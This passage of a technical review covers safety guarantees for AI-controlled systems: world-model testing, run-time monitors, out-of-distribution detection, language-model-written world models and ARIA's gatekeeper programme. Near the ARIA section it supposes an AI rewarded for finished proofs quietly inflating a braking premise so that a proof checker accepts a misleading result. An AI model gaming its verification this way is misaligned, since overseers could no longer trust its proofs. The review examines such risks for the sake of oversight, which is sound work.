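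Choosing the policy at random for each crossing would not reveal this, because the same people meet both policies and carry their habits from one to the other. Engineers would have to compare whole warehouses over months. The economist Robert Lucas similarly warned in 1976 that an economic policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail when people adapt to the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will shift, because using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

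The world model does not have to predict people's habits if it allows them to do anything physically possible. Suppose it allows a person to walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s. At 2 m/s, the robot takes up to 2.2 s to stop. In that time it travels 2.4 m and the person walks 3.5 m, so it must start to react when the person is 5.9 m away instead of 2.5 m. If its sensors cannot detect people that far away, it has to slow to about 0.95 m/s. Even at that speed, it could not stop in time if someone stepped out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead. It would have to slow to about 0.1 m/s, so barriers at blind corners are probably a better solution.

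### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to test in *closed loop*, where the new policy acts and its actions affect what happens next. In an *open-loop* test, engineers only compare its choices with recorded ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for automated driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a recorded path did not significantly predict the closed-loop score in a simulator. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst score. An open-loop measure of safety, progress and comfort predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But a very cautious system ranked third on that measure and only fifth in closed loop, where slow driving lowers the score.

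Open-loop tests can therefore help engineers decide which systems to try first, though seven or eight systems is a small sample. Closed-loop tests on a real robot take longer and can injure someone if the policy is bad. Running them in a learned simulator is safer, but then the simulator needs testing too. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether an optimiser can find policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

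Engineers can also restrict the new policy to situations that the tests covered well. If the robot may use the loading bay on at most 5% of trips, C falls from 50 to 5 and the error rate is at most 1%. The robot must then take the longer route on most of the trips that the new policy would have shortened. Such limits work for choices the robot controls, such as its route, but not for how crowded the aisles are.

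A less rigid method is to make the planner pay for uncertainty:

score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers often train several models on the same data and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A stricter method from 2020, MOReL, treats any step with a highly uncertain outcome as leading to a state that the system cannot leave. This caution can rule out good policies. When Ariq and Ahmad chose policies by a pessimistic estimate, the average gap from the best policy shrank slightly for the walker, from 0.069 to 0.064 on a normalised scale, but grew for the cheetah, from 0.0004 to 0.0026. The penalty also misses errors that the models share. For example, five models that all leave out water can make similar wrong predictions about stopping on a wet floor.

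Staged deployment limits the harm while engineers collect data under the new policy. They might start with a few trips behind barriers, then allow trained staff into the aisles, and only later run the robot among everyone. If the model's error rate is 10%, 44 trips have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong prediction. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 trips, reaching the same chance takes about 46,000 trips. Engineers also learn little about adaptation in the early stages, because the barriers keep out the people whose habits might change. If they change the policy substantially, they need to start collecting data again.

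## Noticing in operation that the model no longer applies

A warehouse can change long after engineers finish collecting data. Brake pads wear down, cleaners start using another detergent, and the tests gradually stop reflecting the conditions the robot works in. A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether observations are still consistent with the model, so that the robot can switch to safer behaviour when they are not.

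Machine-learning researchers usually study this as *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the data behind a system. For a world model, the phrase covers three separate questions:

- *Novelty*: is this input unlike the test data?
- *Broken premise*: has an assumption of the proof become false?
- *Prediction failure*: are outcomes departing from the model's predictions?

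The answers can differ in the same situation.

| Situation | Novel input? | Broken premise? | Prediction failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hang bright posters in an aisle | Yes | No | No |
| Clear water lies on a floor that looks dry | No | Yes | Yes, but only once the robot brakes |
| Worn brakes average 1.1 m/s² instead of 1.3, but never drop below 1 | No | No | Yes, if the model gives probabilities |

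The guarantee depends on the premises. Novelty and prediction failure matter mainly as signs that a premise may be false.

### Novelty scores

A novelty monitor scores each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Many scores come from a classifier, a network trained to sort images into classes. Some measure how far the network's internal features for a new image are from those for its training images, and others measure how uncertain its classification is.

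In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither kind of score measures whether an image comes from a new source. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance score could pick out pictures of dogs. A random dog picture had a 0.537 chance of scoring as more unusual than a random familiar picture, where guessing would give 0.5. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats. A network that detects people in aisles likewise doesn't need to learn to tell damp concrete from dry.

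In larger networks, keeping only the most informative features improved this figure by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the features that worked best for one set of images made detection worse for others. Li and colleagues also found that larger models, more data and ensembles did not solve the problem.

Detection also has theoretical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study algorithms that train only on familiar data. They prove that if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, no such algorithm can in general learn to detect unfamiliar data with an error that approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow. For the robot, the two overlap if a photograph of clear water on concrete can look exactly like one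 of dry concrete.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger version of this result and disprove a conjecture from the 2022 work.

Detection is possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without such a gap if either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs have a sufficiently smooth probability density. In both cases, engineers must assume something about inputs that nobody has seen.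 Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work universally.

A single score also discards information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, for nearly any such score, several different distributions of inputs produce the same distribution of scores. For example, if the score were an image's average brightness, any two sets of images with the same distribution of average brightness would be indistinguishable.

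Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 98% of its alarms are false. A novelty score may still help engineers choose which recordings to inspect, but it is weak evidence that the premises of a proof hold.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

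A better approach is to monitor the premises themselves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a monitor automatically from a model that someone has already proved safe. Their running example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. A controller reads the level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a net inflow f between −1 and 1 litre per second. The derivation has four steps:

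1. Prove φ → [α*]ψ. If the system starts in a state that satisfies φ, every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, stays within the safety condition ψ.
2. Take two successive sets of readings, x and x⁺, and write down the claim that the model could have gone from the first to the second: ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺). The angle brackets mean that at least one run does so.
3. Simplify that claim with a theorem prover, which replaces the loop by a single pass, solves the equation for the water level and removes whatever is always true.
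4. Keep the conditions that depend on the actual readings. These are the monitor.

For the tank, the result is plain arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where t⁺ is the time since the controller last ran. If every pair of readings passes, each step was possible in the model. The steps join into a possible run of the model, and the original proof covers every such run. The engineers therefore don't have to show in advance that the model fits the tank, because the monitor shows that it has fitted so far. In practice the equation for x⁺ needs some tolerance, or ordinary sensor noise would set off the alarm.

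Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors. Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be simpler, but the alarm would always come too late. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99.4 litres and the controller runs once a second.

| Monitor | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Each command with the commands the model allows | The controller asks for 0.9 litres per second. The limit is 0.6, so a safe default replaces the command. |
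| Model monitor | Each new reading with the previous one | The command was 0.6, but the level rose by 0.7. The monitor detects this after the tank has overflowed. |
| Prediction monitor | Each command with the worst result if the physics differs from the model by a stated amount | The real inflow may exceed the command by 20%, so the limit drops to 0.5. |

The prediction monitor keeps the tank safe until the next reading only if the stated amount is right. If the pipe delivers 40% more than commanded, a command of 0.5 still overflows the tank. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ arbitrarily from the model.

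They generated monitors for the tank and for existing models of cars, trains and a ground robot. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) then produced verified executable code from such models and tested it on commodity robot hardware. Verifying the code removes many software errors, so safety depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as modelled.

### A correct alarm that comes too late

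The warehouse robot's monitor would check that the robot slows by at least 1 m/s for every second of braking. On the wet floor, the robot slows by only 0.8 m/s each second. If each speed reading is accurate to within 0.02 m/s, the monitor will detect the difference within 0.4 s of the brakes taking hold.

By then the robot is travelling at 1.68 m/s and needs almost 1.8 m to stop, but it has less than 1.4 m left. It is already braking as hard as it can, so it hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. The alarm is prompt and correct, but it can only help prevent later collisions.

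Monitoring can only help if some sign of the problem appears before the dangerous moment. The robot could tap its brakes for 0.4 s whenever it enters an aisle, while nobody is near. That would reveal worn pads or oil on the wheels, but not a puddle ten metres further on.

The tap is necessary because no sensor on the robot measures friction. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend their method to such cases by drawing conclusions about an unmeasured variable from how measured ones change. This works only if the hidden variable affects something measurable soon enough for the system to respond. In their review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle. The robot's observations may all agree with the model until the obstacle reappears, perhaps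 too close for the robot to stop.

### Betting against the model

A premise about probabilities needs a different kind of monitor, because a single reading rarely refutes it. Suppose the model gives weak braking a probability of 5% at each stop, whatever happened at earlier stops. A monitor can bet that the rate is really 20%. Its score starts at 1 and changes at every braking:

- after a weak braking, multiply it by 0.20/0.05 = 4;
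- after any other braking, multiply it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842;
- if it reaches 1,000, raise an alarm.

If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call a score of this kind a *test martingale*. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how often it can become large:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the alarm is set at a score of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the robot runs. This is because a gambler who starts with 1 unit, makes only fair bets and stops on reaching 1,000 ends with at most 1 unit on average, so if p is the chance of reaching 1,000, then 1,000p cannot exceed 1. Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). The real chance is usually a little lower than the bound because the score tends to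 jump past the threshold instead of landing on it, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out.

An ordinary significance test lacks this property. If engineers tested each day's data separately at the 5% level, a correct model would fail about once every 20 days.

If the true rate has become 20%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.2 ln 4 + 0.8 ln 0.842 ≈ 0.14 per braking. It has to grow by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which takes about 50 brakings.

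| Alarm threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Typical delay at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | 21 brakings |
| 100 | at most 1% | 33 brakings |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | 49 brakings |
| 1,000,000 | at most 0.0001% | 99 brakings |

About ten of those 50 brakings will be weak, rather than the two or three the model predicted. If each weak braking has a one-in-ten chance of injuring someone, the chance of an injury before the alarm is nearly two thirds. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is about 1%. Lowering the threshold helps only a little, because even a threshold of 20 takes at least three weak brakings to reach. The method therefore suits departures from the model that are each unlikely to hurt anyone.

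### Slow changes and long quiet periods

The delay of 50 brakings also assumes that the monitor bet on the right rate. If the true rate is 10%, twice the model's rate, the score shrinks on average and the alarm will probably never sound. The engineers can divide the initial stake equally among bets on 10%, 20% and 40%. A rise to 20% then takes up to about 57 brakings to detect, and a rise to 10% takes about 390.

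A second problem is that detection takes longer if the model has been right for a long time before something changes. The score shrinks during that period and has to recover before it can reach the threshold. After 1,000 normal brakings, a rise to 20% would typically take another 720 brakings to detect.

Engineers can avoid this by starting a new bet of 1 unit at every braking and adding up all the scores. They then detect a change within about 50 brakings, because the bet that starts when the change happens would reach 1,000 by itself in that time. But the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. While the model is right, the total grows by 1 per braking on average, so the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 brakings on average. At 200 brakings a day, there could be a false alarm every five days. Raising the threshold to 100,000 increases the average time to a false alarm to at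 least 500 days, and the detection delay to about 80 brakings.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop a general form of this approach and give explicit limits on the worst-case average delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the chance of any false alarm, rather than the average time until one, often lengthens the delay.

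### Recent monitors for world models

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* extends betting to models that give a set of possible probability distributions. A bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. In one example, a simulated agent on a line moves as intended with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies the score by 1.1 after an intended move and by 0.4 otherwise is fair, because its highest average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. For a broad class of such models, the paper proves that for any monitor, there is a betting monitor with the same limit on false alarms that raises the alarm at least as early on every run.

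A monitor can still miss a model error if it ignores the relevant features. In the same example, an unmodelled wind raises the success rate to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is 0.75, as the central model predicts, so a monitor that ignores direction could miss the wind. The proposed monitors mix many bets and can use features such as position. In tests on 925 cases across 23 environments, they detected errors sooner than existing monitors and missed fewer.

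*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how well a model has predicted so far instead of raising an alarm. It scores each prediction of the next state and reports an interval that, with a chosen probability, contains the average expected score at all times. It took about 260 microseconds per step even with a million possible next states. A version that compares two models often identified the better one after a few hundred observations, though only in simulated benchmarks. Another version gives more weight to chosen events, such as the system leaving a region that the proof treats as inescapable.

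The monitor averages over the whole history, so it can miss a recent change. After 10,000 well-predicted steps, 100 steps that each score 0.5 worse move the average by only 0.005. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that, without assumptions about the environment, good predictions so far imply little about later ones.

Researchers have applied the same betting methods more directly to safety. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests whether a system's risk has exceeded a chosen limit. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors learned functions that are meant to certify that a system stays out of unsafe states.

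### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the robot has a *fallback*, a simpler way of behaving that remains safe when the main model has failed. The Simplex architecture of the 1990s, for example, switches from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex checks whether the controller's choices are safe and also whether the physical surroundings fit the model.

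In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always correct a bad command if it replaces the command before it takes effect. The fallback can correct a physical departure from the model only if it steps in when the departure starts, but the monitor can't detect the departure until its effects are measurable.

Continuing at no more than 0.68 m/s until somebody has inspected the floor is a better fallback for the robot than an emergency stop, which relies on the same brakes that the alarm has just put in doubt. At that speed, the robot can stop within 2.5 m even if its brakes achieve only 0.1 m/s². The brakes are much more likely to achieve that than the 1 m/s² originally assumed.

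The robot also has to reach that speed in time. Slowing from 2 m/s to 0.68 m/s takes up to 3.9 m if the brakes achieve 0.5 m/s², and 18 m if they achieve only 0.1 m/s². Each second of delay in detection adds another 2 m. A fallback that is safe once it is running can therefore still fail to protect the person if they are 2.5 m away.

### Does monitoring make an accurate model unnecessary?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI sometimes answer doubts about world models by saying that a system can watch for signs of error and switch to a safe mode. Ammann more modestly describes run-time monitoring as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection. The programme also considers certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system.

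The reply works for gradual changes such as brake wear. A robot can tap its brakes while nobody is near, detect the problem, and then move more slowly. The reply also works for bad commands that a monitor can block, which may include many actions of an AI system that operates through software. But identifying dangerous commands still requires some model of their consequences. An AI system that has sent confidential files to a stranger cannot get them back after noticing that its model of the recipient was wrong.

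Monitoring can help a great deal. Suppose one stop in a hundred meets a floor slicker than the model allows, and the monitor and fallback together prevent harm in 90% of those cases. The chance of an unprotected stop then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the guaranteed probability of making 1,000 stops without an unprotected one rises from almost zero to 37%. But the 90% figure also needs evidence, and engineers can measure it only for hazards they know how to stage.

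Monitoring therefore lets the detailed model be less accurate, but the robot still needs a true premise about how weak its braking can get and enough warning to act. The robot gets no warning of a puddle directly in front of a person, so the model has to allow for the puddle beforehand.

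## Models written by AI: well-formed versus faithful

An engineer who has seen cleaners mop the aisles can include puddles in the robot's world model before the robot encounters one. But a language model that writes the world model from a written description may omit them, and the code will still run.

A model is *well-formed* if it runs and is internally consistent. For example, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to one, and every action leads to a state that exists. A model is *faithful* if it matches the situation it is meant to represent. A robot model in which every floor is dry can be well-formed, but it is not faithful if some of the real floors are wet.

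Software can check well-formedness from the model alone. To check faithfulness, someone has to compare the model with something outside it, either a description or measurements. A model of a warehouse robot can be compared with a description before anyone builds the robot, but if the description does not mention mopping, the model can match it exactly and still fail in the warehouse.

### Five language models as authors

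Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn written descriptions into *partially observable stochastic games*, which specify the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probabilities of what happens next and what each player can observe. The benchmark has 44 situations. Ten are toy environments with hand-written models, which the researchers used to test their scoring. The 410 AI-written models in the main results cover nine simple games, nine open-ended situations and 14 situations in which local customs matter.

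The games give the clearest results, because each has a reference model written by a person. Each language model attempted each game three times, which gave 135 candidates. All but one passed a mechanical audit of well-formedness. Only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean structural score of the valid candidates was 0.366 out of 1. The researchers calculated that score as follows:

1. Pair up the players, states and actions of the two models, so that different names do not count as errors.
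2. Follow both models for up to three transitions from the start.
3. Compute a match score from the states that follow each action, their probabilities and the places where the game ends.
4. Divide it by the score that the reference gets when compared with itself. This is *coverage*, and omissions lower it.
5. Divide the match score by the candidate's score against itself. This is *precision*, and additions lower it.
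6. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Suppose the reference scores 10 against itself, an oversized candidate scores 40 against itself, and the match score is 8. Coverage is then 8/10, or 0.8, precision is 8/40, or 0.2, and F1 is 0.32.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
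| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Coverage exceeds precision in every row, so the main error was adding structure that the games don't have. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the description explicitly ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. Of the 107 candidates that did not match exactly, 99 had the wrong number of endings.

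In the open-ended situations, the language models usually erred by leaving things out. Four of the five had a precision of 0.77 to 0.86 but a coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38. Claude Opus 5 again added more than the others. These scores are not comparable with those for the games, because they are based on lists of features instead of whole models.

The 0.366 may understate how faithful the typical model was, because the score penalises a model that harmlessly splits one state into two. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored only 0.68 to 0.78, which Djaffal and colleagues attribute to finer branching. A more capable language model may write more detailed world models and score lower as a result, so the ranking is weak evidence about which language model to trust. Conversely, the three-transition limit can raise scores, because it hides any differences that appear later. The researchers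 have not yet done their planned human annotation, and their automated checks of meaning passed all 135 game candidates, including the one with invented bids. OpenAI and Anthropic both have newer models than the ones tested.

### Why one wrong element changes the calculated risk

A verifier calculates the probability of harm from the model, so anything the AI adds or omits can change the result. Suppose the robot would actually hit someone on one crossing in 1,000. If the AI invents a remote operator who halts the robot in nine emergencies out of ten, the calculated risk drops to one in 10,000. If the AI leaves people out of the aisles, the calculated risk drops to zero. If the AI invents a hazard, such as oil on every floor, the calculated risk is too high, and the robot drives more slowly than it needs to.

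F1 treats these errors alike, but they affect a safety proof differently. Extra hazards make the proof harder without making it unsound, whereas invented protections and missing hazards can make a dangerous robot look safe. Engineers who compare an AI-written model with a reference should therefore first separate the differences that can hide danger from those that only make the proof harder.

Djaffal and colleagues found that a seemingly irrelevant detail can change what a model allows. In one situation, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint with no evidence. When the description placed the office in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the label was "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. Any calculation of which outcomes the robot can reach would therefore change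 with the label. The researchers generated only one model per label, with some randomness, so part of the difference may be chance.

### Programs that run but do not fit the data

Where measurements exist, software can compare an AI-written model with them directly. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code that software can fit to data. Of the programs that ran, between 15% and 47% were statistically wrong, depending on which language model wrote them. A typical mistake was to use a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows, as the first number test for earthquakes did.

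Ordinary unit tests caught none of these errors because they checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. Checks against data caught 62% to 78% of 200 programs with deliberately introduced errors, and wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs. These checks do not need a correct program for comparison. Another check, which fits a program to data that the same program has simulated, caught only 5%, because a wrong model can still be consistent with itself.

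Xu and colleagues then had seven of the more capable language models repair 98 of their faulty programs, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback to the author | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Which features of the data the program failed to reproduce | 84% |
| A code review by another language model | 71% |
| None | 46% |
| The results of the unit tests | 36% |

The last row suggests that passing a well-formedness test can do harm, because the author takes the pass as a reason not to revise the program.

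These checks cannot detect a wrong causal structure that fits the data as well as the right one. For example, operators slow down in crowded aisles, so the old logs show more near misses at low speed. A program that treats low speed as the cause of near misses would pass a check against those logs.

### AI critics

In *automated model criticism*, an AI system also chooses the tests. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, set out a procedure on which later systems build:

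1. A language model reads the world model's code and a description of the data, but not the data themselves.
2. It writes several *test statistics*, short programs that each reduce a dataset to one number. For the robot, one might be the average stopping distance on wet floors minus that on dry floors.
3. Software runs each statistic as a posterior predictive check. The *p-value* is the share of simulated datasets with a value at least as large as the real one.
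4. If a p-value is small enough, a language model receives the failed test and revises the model.

The language model may propose a pointless test, but it does not decide whether the tested model fails it. A correct model will fail some tests by chance if there are enough of them, so CriticAL applies the *Bonferroni correction*, which for 24 tests at the 5% level requires a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.002. In experiments with known answers, the rate of false findings stayed close to the chosen level. On 82% of the real datasets, the revised models beat the original human-designed ones by more than two standard errors.

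A revised model needs new data, for the same reason as a model that engineers have widened to fit. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects its own. The system writes models of human judgement, criticises them, and recruits people online for experiments chosen to tell the surviving models apart. In one task, participants guessed which object a speaker meant. The researchers tested the best model from each of three separate runs in a new experiment with 1,108 participants and a preregistered analysis. After correction for three comparisons, two of the three models beat the best model that the system had started from. The third did not, although it had looked better during its own run.

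In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes new candidate models when the best current model predicts the latest experiment badly. The software then picks the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most. Murphy scores the result on experiments the system has not seen. This method has no guaranteed rate of false alarms, but it needed fewer experiments than competing methods in simulations of chemical reactions, diabetic patients and nerve cells.

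One of the chemical examples shows that a model can predict well without being faithful. The true reaction rate depended only on the amounts of enzyme and one other substance. After 15 experiments, a competing method's formula predicted the rate well enough to pass, though it also included five irrelevant quantities, including temperature and acidity. Murphy's method used only the right two quantities but combined them wrongly, and failed.

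A stricter form of error control comes from Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Language models design one experiment after another to challenge a claim's opposite, such as "this gene has no effect on that protein". Software converts each p-value p into a score

e = κp^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

and multiplies the scores together. If the opposite is true, this is a fair bet of the kind used in run-time monitoring, so accepting the claim once the product reaches 20 limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and two of them are enough.

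That guarantee holds only if each experiment tests something that follows from the claim's opposite, which a language model has to judge. The agents' training must also be independent of the test data, because a language model trained on papers about a public dataset may choose tests already known to succeed on it.

### When author and critic share a blind spot

If a language model leaves water out of the robot's model, a critic trained on much the same text may not include a wet floor in its tests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agreed more when the models were accurate or came from the same developer.

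Reading the models' internal activations has not solved this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models with verdicts read from their activations. The internal readings reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because each reading was more accurate. Errors in the internal readings were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts (0.28 compared with 0.25).

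If author and critic each overlook a hazard in 10% of models, a correlation of 0.25 between their mistakes means that both overlook it in just over 3%, instead of the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent. The study used fixed factual claims, so the correlation for world models could be higher or lower.

Writing tests after the code can make things worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests written by language models after faulty code had a detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than for tests written independently. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), one reason is that a language model can treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it. For example, a test might require the robot to always stop within 2.4 m, its stopping distance on a dry floor.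 That test would reject a correct model of the wet floor, where the robot needs 2.9 m.

Engineers can have the critic write tests from the description before it sees the model, and they can use a critic from another developer. People should add tests too, since *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that AI errors in code cluster tightly while human errors are more varied. Measurements are still needed. A wet floor lengthens the stop even if neither author nor critic considered it, so a random sample of ordinary working days can expose a hazard they both missed, if the hazard is common enough to appear in the sample.

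Fresh measurements also address the risk that a model has already seen the answers in its training data. Another remedy is to make up the correct answer, so that no paper contains it. Prystawski and colleagues simulated participants who followed "alien" rules, such as judging a sequence of coin flips more random the more heads it contains. Their system recovered these rules even better than it recovered rules from the scientific literature, so it was not just recalling published theories.

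### What ARIA expects of AI-written models

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has bet that AI systems can write formal models. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

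The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to write the models and proofs without special training. ARIA cancelled the funding round for that training and moved £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Another reason, according to Ammann, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

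Under the revised thesis, people and fleets of AI agents would develop world models together, with software that shows human auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann's remark that trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions explains the emphasis on auditing. The thesis leaves open how much of this work AI agents can do, which depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

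The change of course seems sensible for software, whose relevant surroundings are often easier to describe completely. But it probably means we will have less evidence, at least at first, about whether AI can write faithful models of places like warehouses.

ARIA's planned database would accept a theorem only if a trusted program has checked its proof. Dalrymple argues that AI systems would find such a checker much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. This is true of the proof, but an AI system could still cheat by changing the premises. If it were rewarded for finished proofs, it could assume that the robot always brakes at 2 m/s², twice the minimum in the original model, and the checker would accept a valid proof that the robot stops within 1.4 m. To catch this, an auditor has to ask which braking test produced the 2 m/s² figure and what floor it was run on.

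## How much failure-free evidence a guarantee needs

An auditor who traces a braking figure back to a test still has to ask how many stops the test included. Suppose the robot made n stops and none went wrong. If each stop goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can reject any p that would make the record very unlikely. With a cut-off of 5%, the largest p they have to keep satisfies

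(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if a robot makes n stops without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean stops, that limit is 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the n stops fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so after 300 stops a perfect robot and one that fails once in 10,000 stops will usually both have the same 1% limit.

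### Targets that testing cannot reach

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is not unreasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

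They reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer who wants even odds of 10⁶ more hours without failure, but can test for only 10³ hours, essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

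Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

Butler and Finelli's NASA study from the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated this process. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

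Redundancy does not solve this problem, because its calculated benefit depends on programs failing independently. If three separately written programs vote, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests also cannot establish independence at these levels. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

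Butler and Finelli find an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target is 16 days. Few real-time control systems receive inputs so rarely.

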